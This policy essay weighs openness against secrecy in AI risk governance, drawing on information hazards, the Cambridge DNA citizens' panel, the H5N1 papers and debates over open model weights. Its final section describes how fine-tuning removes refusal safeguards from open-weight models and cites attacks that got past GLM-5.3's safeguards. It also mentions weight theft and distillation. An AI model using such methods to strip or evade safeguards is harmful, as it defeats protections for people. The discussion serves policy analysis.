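# Public Scrutiny and Secrecy in AI Risk Governance: Which Decisions Can Be Opened

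## What each side asks for, and why the two demands conflict

On 4 December 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to give a committee of the British Parliament the full text of an outside report on its research. White (2026), writing for the company in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said the missing passages were commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers. In a reply with the same title that day, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote that members needed the evidence to judge the risks to the country and asked to read it in confidence.

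A small number of companies build the most capable AI models, and everyone else learns about those models mainly from what the companies choose to publish. Digital democracy movements, which want citizens to share in decisions about technology, ask for the data, the deliberation and the decisions to be open. Many people who work on AI safety also want developers to publish more, but they would keep some things secret, above all a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone who has them run and alter the model), the details of hazardous capabilities, and the contents of security tests.

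Few people on either side want everything open or everything closed. Kwon (2025) argues for AI transparency in *Democracy in the Dark*, but he compares the disclosures he wants to nutrition labels on food and would let companies keep their proprietary code secret. The two sides disagree about which particular items should be open and who gets to decide.

### How true information can do harm

The safety side's vocabulary comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition does not cover harm from lies or mistakes.

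Information can be hazardous at several levels of detail. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without them. A physicist who hears that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be able to work out the rest, and if someone else tests one successfully, she also learns that the work can succeed. An attention hazard can arise even from facts that are already in print. An attacker has countless ways to do harm to choose from, and public worry about one of them shortens the search. If a government talks constantly about defence against viruses, its enemies may conclude that viruses are worth investigating as weapons.

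Attention hazards are especially awkward for democracy because public debate draws attention. Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom points out that clumsy suppression often backfires, as with *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. His catalogue doesn't amount to a case for secrecy. He doesn't estimate how common or serious these harms are, and he thinks that in many cases the best response is to do nothing. Where some response is necessary, it may be to leave certain research undone, or to publish more if the danger comes from incomplete knowledge. He also warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests.

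### The case for publicity

The democratic argument starts from consent. *Secrecy and Democratic Decisions* (Chinen, 2009) compares collective decisions to contracts. They bind people only if those people have in some meaningful sense agreed to be bound, and an agreement means little if the other party withheld relevant facts. The paper's hard case is the Iraq war. Before the 2003 invasion, the American government argued, partly from classified information, that Saddam Hussein was developing weapons of mass destruction and had ties to the terrorists who had attacked the United States. Congress and the United Nations debated the matter heatedly, but the public could not check much of the evidence. Both claims turned out to be false.

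The argument also concerns accountability. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) describes citizens as a principal and their representatives as the agent who acts for them. Citizens cannot hold their representatives to account if they cannot see what those representatives are doing, or why. The article argues that the same relationship also limits what citizens can demand to know, because they authorise their representatives to govern, and that authority includes some power to keep secrets.

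Citizens do not elect AI companies to act for them, so this reasoning must be adapted before it applies to those companies. One argument is that legislators and regulators answer to citizens and need to know what companies are doing in order to govern them. A more direct argument comes from Bruno (2017), who in *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* derives duties of transparency from the values of representation, liberty and equality, and holds that they bind private actors as well as public ones. The first argument is easier to defend, but it supports only disclosure to officials, plus whatever the public needs in order to judge those officials.

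Openness can also help correct errors. According to The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, secrecy made it easier for the French nuclear tests in Polynesia to poison thousands of civilians with radiation. Openness helps more when outsiders know something that insiders do not. The legal scholar Peter Swire contrasted open-source software, where strangers find flaws and programmers fix them, with a minefield, whose owners have little to learn from outsiders about where to put the mines.

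Demands for openness can also be used to exclude inconvenient evidence. The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency, made in the name of transparency, to disregard any research whose underlying data were not fully public. The proposal would have ruled out studies that rely on confidential medical records.

### Secrets that the public has agreed to

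Dennis Thompson, a political theorist at Harvard, describes the conflict in his article "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Some policies fail if the public knows about them, but the public cannot approve a policy it does not know about. Thompson writes, in a passage Chinen quotes, that sometimes "the act of evaluating defeats the policy or undermines the process".

Police checkpoints for drunk drivers show both the problem and Thompson's solution. If the police announce the time and place, drunk drivers take another road. But the checkpoints still work if the police chief says openly that the department runs them and keeps the times and places secret. Citizens can then debate the practice and end it if they dislike it. Thompson generalised this into a principle of second-order publicity, under which a secret may be legitimate if the decision to keep it was public.

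The principle rules out what Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls deep secrets, where a small group of officials conceals even the fact that it is concealing something. Pozen argues more broadly that secrets differ in how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Bruno, whose dissertation Thompson supervised, adds that officials should ordinarily publish their final decisions and the principles that guide them, and that almost every government secret should expire.

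Bruno offers two fallbacks for cases in which even the barest explanation would spoil a tactic. Officials could disclose only whether the tactic deceives or coerces people, and how much suspicion they need before using it. Or an independent reviewer could read the details in confidence and vouch for them in public. He concedes that using a reviewer does not resolve the dilemma, because the public then has to rely on the reviewer.

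It is hard to decide how general a second-order rule, a public rule about what may be kept secret, should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) discusses this problem in connection with Immanuel Kant, who held that a political principle is unjust if making it public would defeat its purpose. A plan to raid the mafia on a given date fails that test because the mafia would hide, but a policy of occasional surprise raids passes. Almost anything passes if it is worded vaguely enough. A rule that a company "may withhold dangerous information" would survive any public debate, but it would not resolve any dispute over what to withhold. To be useful, a second-order rule has to name the kinds of information it covers, who applies it and when the secrecy ends.

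The other difficulty is that second-order publicity can justify keeping a secret without justifying a decision that rests on it. People can judge whether checkpoints are a good idea without knowing the date of one. In the Iraq case, however, citizens needed the withheld evidence to judge the case for war, and knowing that intelligence agencies keep secrets did not help them.

### Leaving it to the experts

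Another option is to leave such decisions to people who can see the secrets and understand them. The Yale political scientist Robert Dahl saw the appeal of this early. In a 1953 essay, excerpted by the nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2016), he called it "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes were not working effectively for atomic energy. He later discussed this alternative in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship*. Guardians, as Dahl defines them, would need the technical and moral knowledge to see how to achieve the public good, and the will to pursue it.

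Shaveko, in *The democracy and substantive justice*, lists three of Dahl's arguments for democracy: the people are no less competent than any elite in matters of moral truth; an elite that knew the moral truth would act on it only if the people controlled that elite; and only the people can say who belongs to the elite. Shaveko rejects all three, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

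He is plainly right about technical skill. Most citizens cannot tell how much an AI model would help someone build a biological weapon. But an expert who can tell has no special standing to decide how much of that risk other people should bear in return for the model's benefits. The argument about control also holds even if the experts are wiser than everyone else, because it concerns what they would do with nobody watching. Thompson's principle allows experts to keep secrets on the public's behalf, but they become guardians in Dahl's sense once the public can no longer change the rule on secrecy or replace them.

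### When publishing helps defenders more than attackers

How much harm a publication would do is partly an empirical question. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) identified factors it depends on, in response to AI researchers who had borrowed a maxim from computer security, where disclosing a flaw often gets it fixed.

Publication helps attackers less if they would have gained the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another. Researchers often add that another group will publish soon, but Shevlane and Dafoe refuse to count this and tell researchers to ask what decision they would want the whole field to take. Attackers must also be able to use what they read. That depends on whether they follow and understand research, whether the publication contains everything they need, and whether they can use defensive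 knowledge to attack, as when a detector's design shows how to evade it. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply a result but not to find it, a range of skill that Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone".

Defenders, too, may already know what a publication would teach them, or be unable to use it. Otherwise, the benefit to them depends on how many more people will start looking for a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can be spread. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from a single ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which had to be done door by door. In the extreme case, publishing the blueprint of a uranium centrifuge would not help anyone build a better bunker.

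Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publication does in computer security. AI imitates people, so its misuse tends to exploit social habits, which can't be patched. By the time they wrote, for example, criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, exploiting the fact that people recognise one another by voice. The paper's examples are now dated. Where a model is dangerous because it can find software flaws, defenders can patch those flaws, and much depends on how fast they install the patches.

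Some invented numbers, purely illustrative, show how the factors combine. Suppose 1,000 criminal groups would use a new method of bank fraud if they had it, each attempting thefts worth 100,000 dollars a year. A hundred groups will find the method unaided. If its discoverers publish it, a third of the other 900 will manage to apply it, which makes 400 groups in all. Then:

yearly losses = groups with the method × 100,000 dollars × (1 − share of thefts that defences stop)

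If the banks hear nothing, their ordinary checks stop 10 percent of the thefts. Once they know, the share stopped is the effectiveness of the remedy times the share of banks that adopt it. If a patch for a software flaw is 90 percent effective and every bank installs it, it stops 90 percent of the thefts. If the best remedy for faked voices is 50 percent effective and 40 percent of banks adopt it, it stops only 20 percent.

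| Yearly losses, in dollars (invented) | Software flaw | Faked voices |
|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 9 million | 9 million |
| Tell only the banks | 1 million | 8 million |
| Publish | 4 million | 32 million |

Compared with silence, publishing reduces losses from the software flaw but more than triples losses from faked voices. With 400 groups at work, defences would have to stop more than 77.5 percent of thefts for publishing to do better than silence. Telling only the banks gives the best result in both columns. This is the reasoning behind coordinated disclosure, in which those who can fix a flaw are told before the details are published. But that works only while the defenders are few enough to keep a secret. If the remedy for faked voices is for every customer to grow suspicious, the public has to be told.

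Shevlane and Dafoe's framework also weighs only effects on security. They acknowledge that it leaves out other benefits of openness, including greater civilian control of science.

### What to open, and to whom

"Opening up AI" can refer to quite different things, with different dangers and different uses to a citizen.

| What a developer could open | What an attacker or rival might gain | What outsiders could judge |
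|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A working model, free of the developer's controls | How the model behaves, without asking permission |
| Training methods | A shortcut to a comparable model | What is driving progress, and how fast |
| Capability findings | News that some kind of harm is feasible | How dangerous the model is |
| Test contents | Hazardous details, or a way to prepare a model for the test | Whether the test measured what the developer says |
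| Incidents | An attack to copy before others fix the flaw | Whether safeguards hold up in use |
| Decision rules | A threshold to stay just below | What would make the developer stop |
| Decisions | Usually little | Whether the developer followed its own rules |

Items lower in the table tend to be less dangerous to disclose but no less valuable to voters. Shevlane and Dafoe observe that weights matter most to people who could not afford to train a model themselves, while a scientific insight matters most to highly capable groups that had narrowly failed to discover it themselves. Structured access is a middle option between publishing weights and locking them away, in which people use or study a model through a controlled service.

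A developer can disclose information to everyone, or only to vetted researchers, third-party evaluators (outside organisations that test models or examine safety claims), legislators or regulators. Regulators may have the power to order a company to act. Legislators can change the law and must answer to voters, though few could assess a technical finding without help. Evaluators have that expertise but often depend on the developer for access. Vetted researchers may notice errors that nobody had thought to look for. Kwon would give detailed reports to experts and plain-language explanations to lawmakers and the public.

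A developer has a reason to begin with a small audience, because it can add readers later but cannot recall a published file. However, Bruno takes up the philosopher Sissela Bok's observation that secrecy spreads within an organisation until people practise it by reflex.

### Three reasons for withholding

The misuse reason for secrecy is that attackers could use the information to do harm, which Bostrom calls an enemy hazard. The acceleration reason is that the information would help other AI developers move faster. This is close to Bostrom's development hazard, the danger that progress in a field brings no matter who makes it. He gives the example of a country far ahead of its rivals that rushes to invent the next weapon, which may only hurry everyone towards more destructive wars. The commercial reason is that competitors would profit, whatever the effect on safety. Bostrom calls this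 an intellectual property hazard.

Each reason for secrecy applies to different readers. The misuse reason is a strong argument against publication, because anyone might be an attacker, but a weak one against showing a document to a regulator in a secure room. The acceleration and commercial reasons apply to readers who build AI, and to others only insofar as they might leak what they read. If the true reason is acceleration, disclosure could endanger everybody, whereas if it is commercial, disclosure costs the company money. A legislature may decide that the public's need to know is worth that cost, as it does when it makes firms publish their accounts.

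The same passage can be both valuable to rivals and likely to speed up their work, and White gave both reasons for secrecy in a single sentence. One way to tell which reason applies is to ask whether the company would license the method to a competitor at the right price. If it would, it is not keeping the method secret for fear of acceleration.

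## Two precedents in biology: the Cambridge citizens' panel and the bird flu papers

Biologists argued about openness and secrecy long before AI developers did. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some genetic research at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and asked a panel of residents whether the work could safely resume. In 2011 an American government board asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on bird flu, but changed its mind three months later.

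### How a Harvard laboratory reached the city council

Recombinant DNA research joins DNA from different organisms. When the technique was new, scientists could not rule out that it would produce a dangerous microbe. In 1974 many molecular biologists agreed to postpone the experiments that worried them most, and the following year scientists met at Asilomar, California, to discuss how to proceed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines in June 1976. These ranked experiments by the physical containment they needed, from P1 for the least hazardous to P4 for the most. They also called for biological containment, the use of strains that were unlikely to spread to people.

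Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory, and in February 1976 it announced a public meeting in the classified advertisements of a local newspaper (Scheffler, 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The notice mentioned research on tumours and viruses but not recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several Harvard biologists thought the laboratory unsafe, and worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review the plan. On 8 June the weekly *Boston Phoenix* put the story on its cover. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had quarrelled with Harvard for years, called hearings.

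Crowds overflowed the hearings on 23 June and 7 July. Vellucci told the scientists to "refrain from using the alphabet" because most people in the room would not understand their abbreviations, according to the transcript in MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976). Biologists testified on both sides. When questioners asked whether there was zero risk, the scientists talked about probabilities, which Cambridge Day (2026) reports was poorly received. The council then voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, an article by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People, which wanted the public involved. The moratorium was extended twice and lasted seven months.

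### Nine residents and their powers

The council asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board. In his letter to the council, Sullivan (1976) explained why he had rejected two other designs. He thought that if the board mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would compete to sway the neutrals. He decided against a panel of scientists because scientists were the people in dispute, and he doubted that he could find knowledgeable ones without preconceived views. He was also wary of letting people with an interest in the experiments control them.

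He chose nine residents. The city's health commissioner was to chair the panel, with Daniel Hayes, a businessman and former mayor, as his deputy. The others were a former city councillor, a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a nun who was secretary to a hospital's board, a member of a neighbourhood committee, and Sheldon Krimsky, who taught environmental policy at Tufts University. It was a citizens' panel in that none of its members did the research in question, but it was not a random sample of the city. Two members had held elected office, and Krimsky sympathised with Science for the People. By January, when Dalton reported on the panel in *DNA, Eventually*, it had eight members and Hayes was chairing it.

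Sullivan asked the panel only whether P3 research could harm public health in the city. Members could hire scientific consultants, obtain the plans for P3 laboratories, and request reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. They met twice a week for four months and ran the proceedings like a jury trial, cross-examining experts for and against the research. According to *From Controversy to Cure*, the MIT biologist Phillip Sharp invited them to the institute and explained what its scientists planned to do.

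### What the panel recommended and the council enacted

The panel finished its report on 21 December 1976, and the council received it on 5 January. Members recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions. They declined to settle the philosophical questions that genetic engineering raised, which they considered outside their charge, but they insisted that scientists should not weigh the risks and benefits alone. They thought their independence had helped because, as laypeople, they never worried that the universities might lose funds or researchers if the city imposed a ban.

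On 7 February the council voted nine to none to make the recommendations law. Vellucci had proposed a total ban. When it failed, he voted for the ordinance, then filed an affidavit to record his opposition, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Ackermann, who had steered the panel's proposals through the council, doubted that the city could have stopped the research. She said scientists would carry on in their basements in Belmont, a neighbouring town.

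The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance No. 874* (1977) made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone who did such experiments in the city, including companies. On their own, the guidelines covered only the NIH's own scientists and those it funded. The ordinance mainly added a requirement that every P3 experiment use a host at the biological containment level called EK2, in practice a strain of *E. coli* that rarely survives outside a laboratory. Institutions also had to train their staff, test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, try to detect whether they were surviving in workers' intestines, and report unusual illnesses to the city. Each institution's hazard committee had to include a technician and an unaffiliated member of the community. A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. The city banned any experiment too hazardous for P3 and EK2 containment.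 Violators faced fines of $200 a day and possible closure.

### How people have judged it since

The panel won praise from both sides. The biologist George Wald, who opposed the research, said its members had educated themselves well and shown sober judgment. Matthew Meselson, who supported the research, was also impressed. He had reservations only about the precautions the panel had demanded at P3, which he thought would be enough for P4.

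Contemporaries disagreed about how much the ordinance changed. Time's *Doomsday* described its standards as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. But David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that it stopped him doing work the NIH allowed, and the city's new health commissioner knew of nowhere else in the world with such prohibitions. These accounts are compatible, because the ordinance took its basic safety rules from the federal guidelines but added restrictions that mattered a great deal to anyone whose experiment they ruled out.

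More recent writers credit the ordinance with an unplanned economic benefit. Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that the strict rules created a business-friendly environment that anchored the biotechnology industry in the city. Scheffler found support for this in the internal papers of Biogen, the first biotechnology company to choose a site there. In 1980 a Biogen executive preferred Cambridge partly because the political battle was over, whereas nearby towns might still turn against the company. But Biogen's scientific advisers also insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT, so it is hard to tell how much the rules mattered. About 130 companies now hold permits for biological research in the city.

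Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from recombinant DNA research in Cambridge or anywhere else. If places without Cambridge's extra rules had no crisis either, the safety record can't show that the rules were needed.

Enforcement was the weak point. By 1979 the city's committee had lost so many members that its chair warned it could no longer legally act. In 1980 an inquiry from Biogen revealed that the council had accidentally repealed the whole ordinance in 1978. The council passed a revised version in 1981.

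### What the residents needed to know

None of the panel's decisions depended on secret information. The NIH had published its guidelines, and the panel could ask for laboratory plans and committee reports. The one important fact its members lacked was how dangerous the experiments were, and the scientists didn't know that either. The closest thing to concealment was Harvard's vague advertisement, but dissenting biologists and a newspaper soon made up for its vagueness.

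Openness also created little danger. Sullivan's list of tasks covered containment, monitoring and accidents, not deliberate misuse. A rule that laboratories must use a weakened strain or keep out rodents does not help someone build a weapon. The city could therefore publish its rules in full without risking misuse.

The residents also knew things the scientists did not. When the city reconvened the panel in 1980 to consider Biogen's plans, members learned that many buildings around the site relied on wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, notorious for leaking into basements. A molecular biologist could have worked out how long a bacterium survives in water, but would have had no reason to ask about the pipes. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it. Two years later, a Biogen technician mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered bacteria down a sink.

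### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu is highly dangerous to people who catch it. In 2011 two teams altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands submitted its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted one to *Nature*. The NIH funded both studies.

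That autumn the US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which reviews research that could do harm as well as good. In December the board recommended that the journals publish the papers in redacted form. The NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that nobody knew before these experiments whether H5N1 could evolve to spread among mammals, and that health officials needed to hear that it could, but that the full details would enable other people to make such a virus.

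Besides a deliberate attack, the board feared that the details would draw more laboratories into the work and make an accidental release more likely (Butler and Ledford, 2012, *US Biosecurity Board Revises Stance on Mutant-Flu Studies*). This is close to the acceleration reason for withholding AI research, because both would withhold information from capable people who mean well. Board members first explained their reasons on the record on 2 February 2012 (The Hindu, 2012, *Lab-created H5N1 viruses removed natural barriers*), weeks after they made their recommendation.

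### Why need-to-know sharing failed

Redaction alone would have kept the mutations from the people who watch for flu outbreaks. If they knew which genetic changes mattered, they might spot a dangerous strain in birds or pigs before it spread. So the plan also needed a way to send the full details only to researchers and health officials with a legitimate need for them.

When the board met again at the end of March 2012, no such scheme existed. In its report, the board called the need for one "pressing" and urged the government to build it quickly, but it described the obstacles only as complex questions, many of them legal.

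The scheme was difficult partly because of its purpose. The virus was endemic in several parts of the world, so many of the people who could use the data worked abroad, under other governments and secrecy laws. Someone would have had to decide who qualified, hold the documents, and punish leaks across borders. Adding readers would also have raised the risk of a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each reader independently has one chance in a thousand of leaking the details. The chance of at least one leak would then be about 5 percent with 50 readers and about 63 percent with 1,000. The data would have been harder to keep secret the more useful they were for surveillance, because more people would have needed them.

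The review's late timing made the problem worse. The board said that researchers and funders should deal with such risks early in a project, rather than when a manuscript is ready for publication. By October 2011, when the review began, Fouchier had given a keynote talk at a flu conference, and *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* had covered his work, according to the online timeline *H5N1*. The manuscripts had also gone to two journals.

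Redaction could still have delayed imitators, since a talk and some news stories give less detail than a full list of mutations and methods. But it could not have hidden that the experiment worked, which the board wanted to publish anyway. Both teams had also used well-known techniques, so other laboratories might have repeated the work unaided. In Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, that possibility is one of the factors that weaken the case for secrecy. At best, redaction would have delayed imitators, and without a channel to health officials it would have kept the data from them in the meantime.

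### The reversal

In February the World Health Organization held a meeting where the authors clarified their results and participants discussed unpublished data. A panel at the meeting supported full publication. Fouchier and Kawaoka then revised their papers, and the board reconsidered them in a closed session on 29 and 30 March. Members also received new, unpublished evidence on how the virus was spreading and evolving in the wild, and the agenda included a classified security briefing.

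All 18 voting members supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. They voted 12 to 6 to release the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific corrections. The majority concluded that the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and that the paper therefore offered no immediate route to a weapon. They also thought the data could improve surveillance, and they worried that other countries would see the United States as hoarding health information, which could damage cooperation on flu.

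The six dissenters read the same manuscript and reached the opposite conclusion. They believed that Fouchier's altered viruses spread through the air and appeared to be as lethal as the original strain, and that his paper would help someone misuse the research in the near future. They also thought health officials would gain little at first, because existing surveillance could not detect such a virus in time and focusing too much on laboratory mutations might distract from natural ones. The disagreement was largely about facts, and outsiders had no way to check who was right.

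*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The board still wanted some secrecy, and had told Fouchier to leave out some additional information he had shared with its members, as CIDRAP News reported in *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript* (2012). In its report, the board specified that the paper must not include anything that would let someone make a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air.

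### Who was missing

The board consulted flu researchers, health officials, security experts, journal editors and people who oversaw H5N1 research, some of them from outside the United States. It did not ask ordinary citizens, although a pandemic would have put them at risk. The board could not sensibly have shown them the mutations, but they did not need those details to discuss whether scientists should make such viruses at all, who should approve the experiments, or how much risk of an accident was tolerable. They only needed to know that the teams had made H5N1 spread through the air between mammals.

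The decision to publish, however, depended on how lethal the altered viruses were and how easily someone could copy them. Judging it required the withheld details, unpublished field data and whatever board members heard in confidence. A public debate could have produced a rule about when to redact, but people with access to that information would have had to apply it. In March 2012 the board complained that even scientists lacked specific guidelines for deciding whether to conduct or publish such flu experiments.

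The Cambridge panel also had the advantage of reporting before Harvard had finished its laboratory, so the city could set conditions on work that had not yet begun there. The flu board saw the experiments only after the scientists had done them, when the main decision left was who could read about them.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Cambridge hearings have become a model of public participation in science, as LeMoult (2026) reported in *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production*. The anniversary also brought comparisons with AI, and the MIT Museum's June 2026 symposium, *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy*, covered both the hearings and AI. The comparison supports the idea that laypeople can understand a technical dispute well enough to set sensible conditions, but the Cambridge panel had advantages that a panel on AI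 would lack.

The Cambridge panel was judging public science. The NIH published the rules, and critics in the same university departments as the researchers could explain what was wrong with them. With AI, much of the evidence about a model's dangers belongs to the company that built it. Private ownership doesn't rule out public scrutiny, since Biogen later accepted inspections and health monitoring. But Biogen had to satisfy the city because it needed a building permit and a sewer connection. Some AI companies have consulted the public about their models, and they have no similar obligation to act on the answers.

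The council also treated the risk as local. The people nearest the laboratory could vote for the officials who regulated it, and those officials had legal powers over public health. An AI model trained in one city can be used or misused anywhere in the world. Ackermann's remark about basements in Belmont applies much more strongly to software.

The Cambridge experiments were also easier to contain than an AI model. An inspector could visit a P3 laboratory, and EK2 bacteria would probably die if they escaped, but a stolen copy of a model's weights works as well outside the company as inside it. Inspectors could check a laboratory's precautions without learning anything dangerous, whereas checking whether a model can help build a weapon may involve handling hazardous information.

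The flu dispute is closer to AI in this respect, because the information itself was dangerous. But the flu scientists wanted to publish and an outside board asked them to hold back, whereas AI developers usually want to withhold information that outsiders ask to see. The flu board also had no product to protect, so it had no commercial reason to advise secrecy.

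## Publishing model weights: from GPT-2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

The flu board could ask a journal to cut a list of mutations and print the rest of the paper. A developer can't publish a model's weights this way, because the weights are billions or trillions of numbers and developers have no reliable way to find and delete the ones that give a finished model a particular dangerous skill. They can only publish the weights or withhold them, and they have argued about which to do since 2019.

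### Why a release is final

If a company runs a model on its own computers and customers misuse it, the company can suspend their accounts, add a filter or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, it can do none of these things. A later version with better safeguards doesn't help either, because an attacker can keep using the old one.

The safeguards inside the model are also weak against anyone who holds the weights. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests late in training, after it has absorbed the relevant knowledge, and this does not erase the knowledge. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on examples in which it complies. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) notes that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing techniques for making refusals resist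 tampering. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, at a few thousand dollars of computing.

Some attackers won't need to spend even that. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attacks. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Anthropic published the research and competes with Zhipu.

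### GPT-2's staged release

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained on about eight million web pages to predict the next word in a text. It could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of plausible prose. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. OpenAI published only the smallest version, which had 124 million parameters, and withheld the larger versions and the training data.

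OpenAI said it withheld the full GPT-2 model because people might use it to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, or automate spam and phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or money). It conceded that other laboratories could reproduce the work, but hoped a delay would give researchers and governments time to discuss the consequences. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model on 5 November. Between stages, it shared the larger versions with a few research groups under a legal agreement.

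Many researchers disliked the plan. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its results. In August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full-size model, which they had trained with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They argued that others could easily do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

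Meanwhile, OpenAI's research partners at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the 774-million version and the full model made it more inclined to publish the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for their own ideology. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 percent of the full model's output, a rate it considered too low to rely on alone. When it published the full model, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

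The staged release had little to do with that, because anyone who wanted a model of the same size had been able to download the Brown version for more than two months. More likely, GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals. OpenAI had no way to know this in February, though, and the delay made researchers wait nine months at most.

The public could judge OpenAI's decision without the weights. It needed to know how convincing GPT-2's text was and whether anyone was abusing the model, and OpenAI published its findings on both. Researchers who wanted to test those findings, however, needed the weights.

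### Structured access and its leaks

In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, without publishing the weights. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers, which ran the model and returned an answer. Toby Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) describes this approach, in which the developer controls what people can do with the model and prevents them from altering or copying it. The developer can also screen requests, keep records, limit risky features to certain customers, and correct a mistake after release.

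A developer can also let outside researchers fine-tune a model or examine its internal calculations without releasing the weights. But the developer decides who gets access, sees what they do, and can change the model during an experiment. A scientist who wants to publish unwelcome findings about a company's model may not want to depend on that company's permission.

Structured access also protects people only if the developer can keep the weights from leaking. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online. The flu board's plan to share data with selected readers carried the same risk of a leak.

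Outright theft is another danger. For the research organisation RAND, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) identified 38 ways to attack a developer's systems in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They defined five security levels according to the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
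| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Those agencies' highest-priority operations |

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* suggests that a developer would need help from national security agencies to reach level 5, the highest of its five security levels. If a company withholds weights because a hostile government might misuse them, but protects them only at level 2, it mostly inconveniences honest researchers, since that government could probably still steal the weights.

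Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights by training another model on its answers, which developers call distillation. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had distilled American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

### What open weights offer, and what they risk

Supporters of open weights first point to their value for research. Someone who holds the weights can look inside the model, alter it and repeat an experiment years later, whether or not the developer likes the results. O'Brien and colleagues' work on safeguards, for example, depends on attacking a model in ways no company would allow on its servers.

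The other arguments concern power. If only a handful of companies could run capable models, everyone else would have to accept their terms. A hospital can run an open model on its own machines, so no patient record leaves the building. A small firm can adapt one without asking permission, and a company that dislikes its supplier's prices or rules can leave. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes American firms using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

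Open weights may also help defenders. Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, argues that open weights let more organisations check their own software, including old systems that nobody has looked at for years (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*).

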